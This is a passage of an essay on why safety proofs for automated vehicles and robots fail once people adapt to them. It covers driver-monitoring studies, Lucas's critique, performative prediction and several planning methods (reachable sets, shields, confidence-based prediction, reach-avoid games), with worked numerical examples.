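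A much larger study should help settle the matter. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to analyze recordings of over 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The study will compare their behavior with the automation on and off and examine whether they turn it on when they plan to do something distracting or are getting drowsy.

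### Learning when Tesla's reminders escalate

Most partially automated cars issue a reminder when the driver seems to have stopped paying attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied how people adapt to those reminders. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Together they drove 12,161 miles using Tesla's Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders.

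At the time, Autopilot's only check on the driver's attention was a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car showed an icon of hands on a wheel and a flashing blue light. The driver could clear this reminder by nudging the wheel or turning one of the dials on it. Otherwise the reminder escalated, usually after about 15 seconds, to a beep and then to a continuous tone. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

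| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders cleared at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |

First-stage reminders rose by 26 percent while escalations fell by 64 percent. Both changes make sense if drivers learned the timing. A driver who knows that the first reminder is silent and lasts up to 15 seconds can let go of the wheel, wait for the icon, nudge the wheel and let go again. Repeating this produces many first-stage reminders and almost no escalations. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time they spent looking away from the road rose by 9 percentage points, as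 did the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving.

Drivers also seem to have learned, more innocently, that they had to nudge the wheel for the sensor to register their hands. In the first week, most reminders went to people who had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough. The change can be roughly estimated by multiplying the shares in the table by the rate of first-stage reminders. Reminders to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, probably because drivers had learned to nudge it. Reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190. Hands-off driving around reminders therefore rose much more than the 26 percent increase in first-stage reminders suggests.

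Mueller and colleagues treat escalated reminders and lockouts as signs of prolonged disengagement. But in eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was touching the wheel when the first reminder appeared. Some of these drivers may still have been inattentive, since a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. Others may not have known what the car required, in which case a drop in escalations would partly reflect fewer misunderstandings.

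Mueller and colleagues nevertheless see the results as evidence that safeguards can shape behavior. Drivers learned within about a week to respond before a reminder escalated, and lockouts became rarer. If people adapt this readily to the reminders they get, stricter ones might teach them better habits. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly says in its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that drivers trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

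The drivers' responses to reminders are good evidence for this, but the decline in lockouts is weak evidence because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. The study also had no comparison group that drove without reminders. The researchers coded the drivers' behavior only during reminders and for ten seconds before and after, so the study cannot show how attentive the drivers were during the rest of the trip.

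### Glances that reset the timer

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes should detect inattention better than a sensor in the steering wheel. Ford uses one in BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways as long as they watch the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024 in which drivers using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles.

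BlueCruise depends heavily on the driver in this situation. Above 105 km/h, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford worried that cars would brake for signs and bridges by mistake. Ford also told the NTSB that it did not expect emergency braking in that generation of cars to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these.

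The system warned drivers after they had looked away for five consecutive seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In San Antonio, Texas, a driver traveling at 120 km/h hit a car that had stopped in his lane, killing its driver. In the five seconds before the crash, the driver who hit the stopped car looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, and otherwise mainly at the screen that would have shown his navigation directions. The system rated him as attentive throughout those five seconds and gave no warning.

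None of his glances at the screen lasted more than 1.6 seconds. Glances that short would be safe for a driver with two seconds to spare, according to the formula for looking back too late. But the formula assumes that he took in the situation each time he looked up, and 0.2 seconds was evidently not enough to do that. Five seconds of data can't show whether he had learned to avoid warnings or was just following directions to a charging station. Either way, a record of trips without warnings would be poor evidence that drivers using this system were watching the road.

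The other crash, in Philadelphia, killed two people. The driver had been drinking, was driving at about 116 km/h in a 72 km/h work zone and was probably using her phone. The NTSB found that the camera system could not tell a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held up in front of it.

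## How does a change in behavior undo a safety proof?

The evidence for a proof's assumptions usually dates from before the machine entered service, but the proof applies only if those assumptions still hold once people have got used to the machine.

A machine's *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does, and $B(\pi)$ is how people behave once they are used to that policy. The engineers have evidence that $B(\pi_{\text{old}})$ satisfies the assumption A, where the old policy may be human driving or last year's software. They have also proved that the new machine delivers the guarantee G if $B(\pi_{\text{new}})$ satisfies A. G doesn't follow, because the evidence doesn't show that people's behavior will still satisfy A once they are used to the new policy.

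An environment assumption is *policy-dependent* if its truth depends on how the machine behaves. An assumption about a pedestrian's top speed isn't policy-dependent, but one about the smallest gap she will accept when crossing in front of a car probably is. So is the assumption that a driver watches the road, since people watch less when automation rarely fails.

Li and colleagues give "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that links a machine to its surroundings. Under this assumption, what the machine encounters in service follows the same statistical pattern as the data its engineers used. Engineers can test whether this holds, but if the machine itself causes a shift, they can't observe it until they have deployed the machine.

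Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw this problem in crash statistics. They calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show that an AV causes no more than one death per billion hours. Any change to the planning software would require collecting that much data again, partly because the car and the people around it affect each other. They propose RSS, which avoids measuring crash rates again after every update, but its proof still depends on how hard other people brake. If that changes with the AV's policy, it has to be measured again.

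### Lucas's critique of economic models

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) makes the same argument about the models governments used to compare economic policies. Economists estimated from past data how households and firms behaved, then used the estimates to simulate a new policy. Lucas objected that people choose what to do partly by forecasting what will happen to them. A new policy changes their forecasts and therefore their choices, so the old estimates no longer apply.

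One of his examples concerns inflation. A supplier who sees the price of her goods rise can't tell at once whether customers want more of them or all prices are rising. She produces somewhat more in case it is the former. In simplified notation, total output is

$$y = y_p + c\,(\Delta p - \Delta p^{e})$$

where $y_p$ is normal output, $\Delta p$ is inflation, $\Delta p^{e}$ is the inflation that suppliers expect, and $c$ measures how strongly they respond to the difference. Suppose they expect 2 percent. Output is then above normal in years when inflation happens to reach 3 percent, and an economist who plots the data will find that output rises with inflation. But if the government uses this finding to justify a permanent rate of 3 percent, suppliers will come to expect 3 percent, and output will return to normal.

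Lucas stressed that such a model can forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for comparing policies. Similarly, a model of pedestrians may accurately predict their behavior in recordings its developers held back for testing. If the cars in all the recordings had human drivers, that accuracy is no evidence of what pedestrians will do around an AV.

The error can be large. Lucas considered an investment tax credit that governments turn on about one year in six. Firms would rush to invest while it lasted, and he estimated that its effect would be about 4.5 times that of a credit they expected to be permanent. This rough estimate assumed that firms adjust fully within a year. Economists have since disputed how often his critique matters in practice.

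He thought economists could still estimate how behavior varies with policy if governments followed stable rules that people understood. But AV makers often change their software without telling other road users, who then have to learn from encounters how the vehicles now behave.

### The safe distance when drivers cut in closer

The cut-in data from Waymo's cars can illustrate how little a gap has to shrink before a proof stops applying. Alhuraish and colleagues found a median gap of 9.57 m in front of human-driven cars and 7.58 m in front of Waymos, although their measurements have serious flaws. Suppose an AV is traveling at 44.8 km/h (12.44 m/s) when a car enters its lane at 51.7 km/h (14.36 m/s). The AV takes 0.6 s to respond, doesn't accelerate in that time and then brakes at 6 m/s². The other car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The RSS formula for the safe gap gives

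$$d_{\min} = 0.6 \times 12.44 + \frac{12.44^2}{2\times 6} - \frac{14.36^2}{2\times 8} \approx 7.5\ \text{m}$$

Drivers often slow down after changing lanes. If this driver slows to the AV's speed, the last term shrinks and the safe gap rises to about 10.7 m.

| | 9.57 m gap | 7.58 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Other car still at 51.7 km/h | 2.1 m to spare | 0.1 m to spare |
| Other car at 44.8 km/h | 1.1 m too short | 3.1 m too short |

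The bottom row slightly overstates the shortfall, because the gap grows while the other car is still faster than the AV. If the other car slows at 2 m/s², each gap grows by about 0.9 m but is still too short. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s² before the AV has had time to drop back, the AV hits the car at about 6 km/h in the first case and 18 km/h in the second.

This example is only an illustration, because the speeds and gaps come from medians that may not occur together in any real cut-in, and the response time and braking rates are invented.

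Under RSS, the AV is responsible for neither collision as long as it responds as required, because the other driver moved into its lane at an unsafe distance.

The AV's exposure to crashes can still grow. Suppose it needs a 10 m gap to be safe. In the Waymo data, shorter gaps were 31 percent more common when drivers cut in front of Waymos than when they cut in front of human-driven cars. After each of these cut-ins, the AV would depend on the other driver not to brake hard. But if the AV needed only 5 m, unsafe gaps would be 37 percent less common in front of Waymos. The danger of a shift in behavior therefore depends on which gaps shrink and how much room the car needs.

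### When a minority changes its habits

A proof can also fail without anyone doing anything new. Suppose that a safety case allows for pedestrians to step out too close for the AV to stop once in every 1,000 hours of driving. One in five pedestrians then learns that the car usually stops and steps out like this ten times as often as before. The rest don't change at all. The overall rate is multiplied by

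$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$$

so the event now happens about once in 357 hours. A survey of typical pedestrians would find no change, because four out of five behave exactly as they did before.

This assumes that the people who changed had been no bolder than average. If the boldest fifth had already accounted for half of these events, the same tenfold increase among them would multiply the overall rate by 5.5. The virtual-reality study of automated trucks gives some reason to expect this, because habitual rule-breakers accepted shorter gaps.

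### A buffer that invites closer cut-ins

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs on highways leave at least 2 m of extra room when there is traffic in the next lane, to make up for the difference between the two medians. This would work if drivers kept cutting in as they do now. But if they are cutting in closer because Waymos already leave more room, they could respond to the extra room by cutting in even closer.

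Suppose that drivers cut in $k$ meters closer for every meter of buffer. A buffer of $b$ meters then gains only $b - kb$, so making up a shortfall of $s$ meters takes

$$b = \frac{s}{1-k}$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the engineers add 2 m and find that drivers have taken back 1 m. They add another meter and lose half of it, and so on until the buffer reaches 4 m. If $k$ is 0.9, they need 20 m. If drivers take back a full meter or more for each meter added, no buffer is enough. The gap can't shrink below zero, so $k$ would eventually have to fall, but by then drivers would be almost touching the AV as they cut in.

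Nobody appears to have measured $k$ on a real road, but control engineers have derived the same formula for cars among pedestrians. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method called *conformal prediction*. Engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths and choose a radius that covers, say, 90 percent of the recordings. If a car stays outside that radius around a new pedestrian's predicted position, the probability that it avoids the pedestrian is at least 90 percent. The method requires no theory of how pedestrians behave, but the new pedestrian must be statistically like the recorded ones. That requirement fails if the car changes its policy and pedestrians react.

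In their analysis, $\kappa$ limits how much farther pedestrians may stray for each meter the radius changes. It equals the sensitivity of the car's path to the radius multiplied by the sensitivity of pedestrians to the car's path. If the radius is $s$ meters too small, their rule increases it by $s/(1-\kappa)$ meters. The rule works only if $\kappa$ is below 1, and their proof that repeated updates converge requires $\kappa$ to be below one-third.

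One simulation tested this with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. Two versions of the car kept using an uncertainty estimate made before pedestrians had reacted to the car's current policy. With these versions, the share of pedestrians who stayed within the predicted radius fell almost to zero, against a target of 90 percent. Recalculating the radius after each round, without allowing for the pedestrians' next reaction, also failed in the early rounds.

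A pedestrian can leave the predicted area without being hit, especially if he is moving away from the car. In a second simulation, with drones, every version avoided collisions, even those with outdated estimates. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions in training and hardly reacted to the change in policy. The simulated pedestrian reacts only to the car in front of him and never learns from past encounters, so that first experiment shows how quickly a guarantee can fail even without learning.

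### Can retraining catch up with people?

An obvious remedy is to keep collecting data and retraining the model. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts he is likely to default. The high rate then makes him more likely to default.

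In their framework, $\theta$ stands for a model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people produce once the model is in use. Retraining means finding the best settings for the latest data, deploying them and starting again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss, which measures how badly settings $\theta$ perform on an observation $z$. The model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the settings already in use.

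Retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one-half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. An AV maker could get stuck in a similar cycle if it made its cars more assertive whenever pedestrians took advantage of them and gentler whenever pedestrians held back.

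Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data shift for a given change in settings. The other two numbers describe the loss: $\gamma$ is how sharply it curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast its slope changes as the data or settings change. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. As with the buffer, the process works if people's reaction to each correction is weak enough. If $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$, retraining may never converge.

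Even when retraining converges, the result can be bad. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that allows a lower loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst possible choice. In a simple version, the loss is $-\theta z + \theta^2/2$, the model's setting $\theta$ can range from −1 to 1, and people respond with $z = 0.75\,\theta$.

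An operator who starts at $\theta = 1$ observes $z = 0.75$, for which the best setting is 0.75. On the existing data, switching to that setting would lower the loss from −0.25 to −0.28. But after the switch, people respond with $z = 0.56$, and the loss rises to −0.14. The next retraining raises it to −0.08, and the process ends at $\theta = 0$ with a loss of 0, the highest that any setting can produce. Each update appeared to lower the loss when the operator evaluated it on the data available at the time.

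This example is artificial, and Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when people respond weakly enough. But a stable model can be unsafe for a simpler reason: retraining it to improve predictions doesn't make the predicted behavior safe. Suppose that an AV's model of cut-ins settles at a typical gap of 4 m, which is accurate, so new data no longer change it. If the car needs 7.5 m to stop safely, it is still usually in danger after a cut-in.

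The basic theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. This assumption fails when people learn over months, because the same car can meet cautious pedestrians in its first week and bold ones a year later. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review, describes extensions in which the response builds up over time or people lose trust in a model that has been wrong. Retraining can still converge then, but again only if people's behavior doesn't change too sharply in response to the model.

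### How smoother braking could cause a crash

One part of a machine can change human behavior that another part depends on. For example, a hypothetical AV might have three components, each with its own assume-guarantee contract.

| Component | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The view is clear | It reports where each pedestrian is within 0.2 s |
| Planning | The other two components work, and nobody steps out closer than the car's stopping distance | The car hits nobody |
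| Control | The road is dry | The car stops where the planner chooses, and brakes at 6 m/s² within 0.3 s in an emergency |

Passengers complain that the car brakes late and hard at crosswalks, so the control engineers change how it makes planned stops. From 50 km/h, it used to brake at 4 m/s² for the last 24 m, and now it brakes at 2 m/s² for the last 48 m. It still stops at the right place and brakes at 6 m/s² in an emergency, so the new controller meets its contract.

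This car used to brake sharply when it was stopping for pedestrians. Now it slows down gently, and after a few weeks some pedestrians begin to cross as soon as it starts to slow. But the car also slows down gently for bends. One day it slows from 50 to 35 km/h for a bend, and a woman who thinks it is stopping for her steps out 10 m ahead. The car needs almost 13 m to stop from that speed, and it hits her at about 21 km/h.

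Perception reported the pedestrian in time, the planner commanded full braking at once, and the controller delivered it. The planner also met its contract, because a contract requires a component to keep its guarantee only when its assumption holds, and the planner's assumption was false. An investigator who tested the components one by one would find nothing wrong with any of them. The planning engineers hadn't changed anything, and the control engineers had no reason to think that comfort affected the planner's proof. It did so through the behavior of pedestrians, who appear in neither component's design.

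The story is invented, but pedestrians do use a car's motion to decide when to cross. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews evidence that they often interpret a lower approach speed as yielding, especially when the car is near the crosswalk. They are also more likely to start crossing if a car stops farther away. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), an experiment with autonomous vehicles of varied appearance, participants rated yielding behavior and speed as more important to their decisions than any of the cars' external features. Yielding also affected when they crossed much more than appearance did.

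Some designers want to use this influence deliberately. *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025) presents a planner meant to let AVs control what their movements communicate. But this research concerns how pedestrians read a car during a single encounter, so it doesn't show that smoother braking makes them bolder over months, which the invented crash depends on.

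Contracts that use probabilities can hide the problem too. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, calculates how likely a system is to satisfy "if A then G." Suppose A holds in 99 percent of encounters, and the car fails to meet G in one in 1,000 of those. The contract is satisfied 99.901 percent of the time. If pedestrians become bolder and A holds in only 90 percent of encounters, the figure rises to 99.910 percent, because encounters in which A is false count as successes. The figure improves even though the contract now guarantees nothing in 10 percent of encounters, up from 1 percent. Engineers would notice this only if they also tracked how often A holds.

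### Was the contract merely incomplete?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that accidents like the invented one are normal. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in *System safety engineering* (2014). *System safety* (2018) quotes another passage, which describes "component interaction accidents" and treats safety as a matter of control instead of reliability. On this view, engineers should work out what the whole system must never do and make sure something prevents it.

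In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson describes guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. An AV's surroundings can change as the software's did, even while the AV stays on the same streets.

Engineers who analyze a system part by part assume that each component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, and that there are no feedback loops, according to lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare. The hypothetical AV meets the first condition but not the second, because its braking changes how pedestrians behave, and their behavior determines whether the planner's proof applies.

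A defender of contracts can reply that this contract was incomplete. The planner should have assumed that nobody steps out too close to the car, given how it brakes. Contracts allow this because an assumption can refer to both the machine and its surroundings. Li and colleagues found that engineers rarely state assumptions precisely, and they could reasonably see the crash as another example. Leveson's evidence partly supports the reply. She says that in 40 years of studying hundreds of software-related accidents, she never saw one caused by software that wrongly implemented correct, complete and safe requirements. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe fits this pattern, because the software could not account for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

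The reply is right about the logic. Leveson's warning against proving components safe "in isolation" also applies less to contracts than to simpler methods, because a contract specifies what each component needs from the others. In the invented crash, the false statement was the one about people outside the car, so the crash doesn't reveal a mistake in combining the three contracts.

But completing the contract makes the braking harder to change. Contracts are useful largely because they let engineers replace one component without rechecking the rest, as long as the new one meets the same contract. Once the planner's assumption includes how the car brakes, someone has to recheck that assumption whenever the braking changes. They can't do this by proof alone, because they need to know how pedestrians will behave after months with the new brakes.

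## Can a proof cover people who learn?

Engineers could avoid predicting how people will adapt by proving that the machine is safe for a range of human behavior so wide that people are unlikely to move outside it as they learn. But the wider the range, the less the machine can do.

### Planning for anything a person could do

The most cautious method assumes that a person is trying to cause a collision and is limited only by what her body or vehicle can do. Software computes her *reachable set*, meaning every position and speed she could reach within a given time. The machine then follows only paths that stay clear of that set.

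Suppose that a pedestrian is standing still and can accelerate at up to $a$ in any direction, to a top speed of $v$. The places she can reach within $t$ seconds form a circle. If $t$ is long enough for her to reach top speed, its radius is

$$r = vt - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, assume by default that pedestrians accelerate at no more than 1 m/s² and move no faster than 2 m/s. Under these limits, a pedestrian who starts from rest stays within a circle of radius 4 m for three seconds. With the highest speed and acceleration recorded on the Aachen campus (8.24 m/s and 6.45 m/s²), the radius is about 19 m, and a car that had to stay outside the circle could hardly drive past anyone on a sidewalk.

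Before the car starts on a new path, the software adds a braking maneuver to the end and checks that the whole sequence stays clear of everyone's reachable set. If the check fails, the car continues on the last path that passed, which also ends in a stop. Koschi and Althoff tested this in a parking lot with a self-driving BMW traveling at 2 m/s. When a pedestrian stood in its way, the car could not verify a path past him and stopped. A few seconds later he walked off, and it continued.

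This method guarantees that the car will be stationary in any collision with a pedestrian. Learning can't break the guarantee if the assumed limits are truly physical. But people who learn that the car will wait could leave it stuck, as in Soni and Fox's version of the freezing robot problem.

On faster roads, it is impractical to assume the full worst case, even if nobody learns anything. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) found that this assumption would class cars driving alongside in the next lane as unsafe. The problem is worse when road users may be hidden. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early systems that planned for an infinitely long vehicle emerging at top speed from behind an obstruction. Such planning can cause deadlocks in dense traffic and create danger by making the AV hard for others to predict.

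### Assuming that people obey traffic rules

Koschi and Althoff shrink the reachable sets by assuming that people mostly obey traffic rules. By default, their software assumes that other vehicles exceed the speed limit by no more than 20 percent, don't reverse, and leave a safe distance when they merge in front of the AV.

The result is a guarantee of *legal safety*, which Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) define in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* as an AV never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. They tested their method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The AV followed only safe paths, even when the software that proposed its paths ignored other road users completely. Althoff said the checks did not make the car drive any worse in simulations, according to TUM (2020), the Munich university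 where the researchers worked.

These tests are good evidence that an AV can make such checks in today's traffic without freezing, but the people in the recordings can't adapt to the AV.

Exploitation would break the assumption about merging. Koschi and Althoff explain that the AV has enough free space on a multi-lane road because their software assumes that passing vehicles will not merge directly in front of the AV. If drivers learned that they could cut in closer, the AV would rely on space that they no longer left.

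When the software detects that a road user has broken an assumption, it relaxes or drops that assumption for that road user alone. If a pedestrian accelerates at 2 m/s², the software raises her limit to 2.5 m/s². If a car reverses, the software drops the assumption that it won't, and the car's reachable set grows. *SPOT*, which describes CommonRoad's prediction tool, points out that this leaves the AV less room to drive in.

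Koschi and Althoff ran the prediction software on public roads near Munich during four drives in March 2019. It raised the acceleration limit in 6.9 percent of 15,650 predictions for pedestrians, to an average of 2.18 m/s² and a maximum of 7.41 m/s². It raised the limit in 0.03 percent of predictions for motor vehicles. Most of the apparent violations, across all types of road user, came from measurement errors or gaps in the map, so these figures don't show how often people broke the assumptions.

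This approach works well against an occasional rule-breaker whom the car sees in time. But the software relies on an assumption until someone breaks it, and the first violation may be a pedestrian stepping out when the car is too close to stop. The software returns to its default assumptions for each new pedestrian, so if a whole city had learned to step out at shorter distances, the car would face that first violation again and again.

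Researchers still use this kind of check. *SanDRA* (2025) applies it to driving decisions made by a large language model, which would otherwise have no guarantee.

### Counting on people to brake

Engineers can make an assumption about what people do in an emergency instead of limiting what they normally do. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a *shield* that can be added to any controller and overrides it when the shield can't verify that the next action is safe. The designer chooses a backup action for the robot, such as braking gradually to a stop, and a set of backup actions for the human, such as braking at or above a minimum rate while steering in any direction.

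Before each action, the shield checks whether the robot and the human could still come to a safe stop if both used only their backup actions, whichever backup actions the human chose. If they could, the controller goes ahead, and otherwise the robot takes its own backup action. A robot car can therefore cross an intersection ahead of a human driver who would have to brake only slightly, which it could not do if it treated the driver as an adversary.

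If the robot starts from a safe state, this guarantees that it won't collide with anyone who meets three conditions:

- They never choose to risk a crash that they could avoid.
- They allow for the possibility that the robot will take its backup action.
- They take one of their own backup actions if they can't be sure of avoiding a crash.

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulations, with both simulated drivers and real people who drove with a keyboard.

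Drivers who learn to exploit AVs threaten this guarantee less if they judge the AVs accurately and stay attentive. A driver who cuts in because he expects the AV to brake still meets the guarantee's conditions, provided that gradual braking is enough to avoid a crash. The conditions fail if he overestimates how quickly the AV can slow down, or if he has stopped watching the road because AVs usually make room for him.

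### Limits learned from recorded drivers

Leung and colleagues use data to decide which behavior to allow for. They assume that sensible drivers never get into a position where they couldn't avoid a crash, and they estimate from collision-free driving how quickly drivers let themselves approach one. In simplified form, the limit is

$$\dot{b} \ge -\alpha(b)$$

where $b$ is the driver's margin from a collision, $\dot{b}$ is how fast that margin is changing, and $\alpha$ is a function fitted to the data. Suppose that $\alpha(b)$ is $b$ per second. A driver with a margin of 10 m may then close it at up to 10 m/s, but a driver with 2 m left may close it at only 2 m/s. The full method translates this into limits on steering and acceleration, then computes the worst case within them.

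Leung and colleagues calculated which combinations of position, speed and direction would be unsafe when looking two seconds ahead on a highway. Assuming the full worst case, they classed 10.9 percent of the possible combinations as unsafe, compared with 9.8 percent using the learned limits. The unsafe region was only about a tenth smaller, but it was also much narrower from side to side, so the AV could accept cars driving next to it.

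They then applied both methods to recordings of Los Angeles highway traffic in which nobody crashed. The two methods gave almost the same scores in the most dangerous moments, and both classed a few moments as unsafe. The learned limits therefore seem to keep much of the caution of the full worst case in those dangerous moments, at least among drivers like those in the recordings.

Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if someone exceeds the learned limits. If drivers came to accept smaller margins around AVs than they did in the data, the software would rule out maneuvers they had started making. Engineers could record drivers again and refit $\alpha$, but this would bring back the problems of performative prediction.

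### Becoming more cautious after a surprise

A robot can also adjust during an encounter, by trusting its model of a person less when she does something unexpected. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a standard model in which people usually choose actions that serve their goals:

$$P(u) \propto e^{\beta Q(u)}$$

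Here $Q(u)$ measures how well action $u$ serves the goal the model assumes the person has. Fisac and colleagues treat $\beta$ as confidence in the model, though researchers often interpret it as how rational she is. The model predicts that she will almost certainly take the best action if $\beta$ is high, and that all actions are about equally likely if it is near zero. The robot updates its estimate of $\beta$ each time it observes her.

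Suppose a pedestrian can stay on the sidewalk ($Q = 0$) or step into the road ($Q = -1$). The software allows only two values of $\beta$, 10 and 0.05, and initially assigns them equal probability.

| The pedestrian has | Probability that $\beta$ is 10 | Predicted chance that she steps out next |
|---|---|---|
| Not moved yet | 50% | 24% |
| Stayed on the sidewalk for six steps | 98% | 0.9% |
| Then stepped toward the road | 0.5% | 49% |

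Fisac and colleagues let their robot accept a collision probability of up to 1 percent. After six ordinary steps, a robot using this example's model could therefore pass right in front of her. One surprising step is enough to make it cautious again. (The example leaves out a feature of the real method that gradually gives less weight to older observations.)

To test the method, researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's software didn't know about. The drone that adjusted its confidence almost always kept a safe distance. Drones with fixed high or low confidence came closer to people. In the other two settings, all three drones kept similar distances. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, the adjusting drone was several seconds faster.

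This approach has an advantage when people learn, because it doesn't depend on why someone behaves unexpectedly. But the robot becomes cautious only after the unexpected behavior, so it needs enough room to react. Leaving that room is much easier for a drone with a planned speed of 0.25 m/s than for a car at 50 km/h, which needs 23 m to stop in the example of the pedestrian on the curb.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the probabilities behind it. The software estimates the risk of a whole path from its most dangerous moment alone. Fisac and colleagues say this tends to underestimate the risk, and they rely on frequent replanning to compensate. Their model assumes that people don't react to the robot.

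### What the robot learns and what people learn

*Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) uses reachable sets to analyze how a robot learns about a person, not how the person learns. It treats the robot's current estimate of the person as a state that changes with each observation, then calculates which estimates the robot could reach and how long that could take.

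In the main example, an AV is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that may go straight or turn. The AV can prepare for both possibilities at first and commit to one later. If it commits too early, it may prepare for the wrong one.

| When the AV commits | Average closest distance between the cars | Average distance left to the AV's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Never (it prepares for both throughout) | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
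| After about a third of a second | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| After the longest time it could need to learn the driver's intention | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |

The last two rows are for an AV that starts with no information about which way the other driver will go. A negative distance means the cars overlapped. Calculating the worst-case learning time let the AV get closer to its goal than preparing for both possibilities throughout did, and the cars still stayed apart on average.

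In this example, the other driver has one fixed intention and never learns anything about the AV. Engineers could try to reverse the analysis and calculate what people might come to believe about the AV, and how soon. They know exactly how the AV learns because they wrote its learning algorithm, but they would have to assume a learning rule for people, as Thompson and colleagues did for their simulated cyclists.

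### Games in which people respond to the robot

In Sequential Chicken, each player considers what the other might do. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) uses a different kind of game, called a *reach-avoid game*, to let a robot influence people without putting them at risk. The robot tries to reach a goal without entering a dangerous state, while an opponent tries to stop it.

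In the simulated task, a human arm and a robot arm reach for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated human tries to pick a different kind of object than the robot does. If the robot moves confidently toward a bottle, the human switches to a mug and gets out of its way.

Pandya and colleagues first trained a model to predict the human's movements from the robot's plan. They then trained the robot against an opponent that could choose the worst of the actions the model predicted were likely. Their method, SLIDE, therefore plans for the worst likely action rather than the worst possible one, and which actions count as likely depends on the robot's plan. They ran 1,000 trials in each condition.

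| Robot's method | Simulated human | Collisions | Reached a goal | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Responds to the robot | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Full worst case | Responds to the robot | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction that ignores the robot's plan | Responds to the robot | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Responds to the robot | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE | Never changes objects | 1.8% | 98.1% | 2.0 s |
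| SLIDE | Goes for the robot's object | 3.8% | 96.2% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the next fastest method. The small differences in collisions between the three safety methods could be due to chance. SLIDE also coped with a human who refused to switch objects, because the robot detected this and switched instead. But collisions doubled when the human always went for the object the robot seemed to be targeting. People who had learned to exploit the robot might behave more like this than like the humans in its training data.

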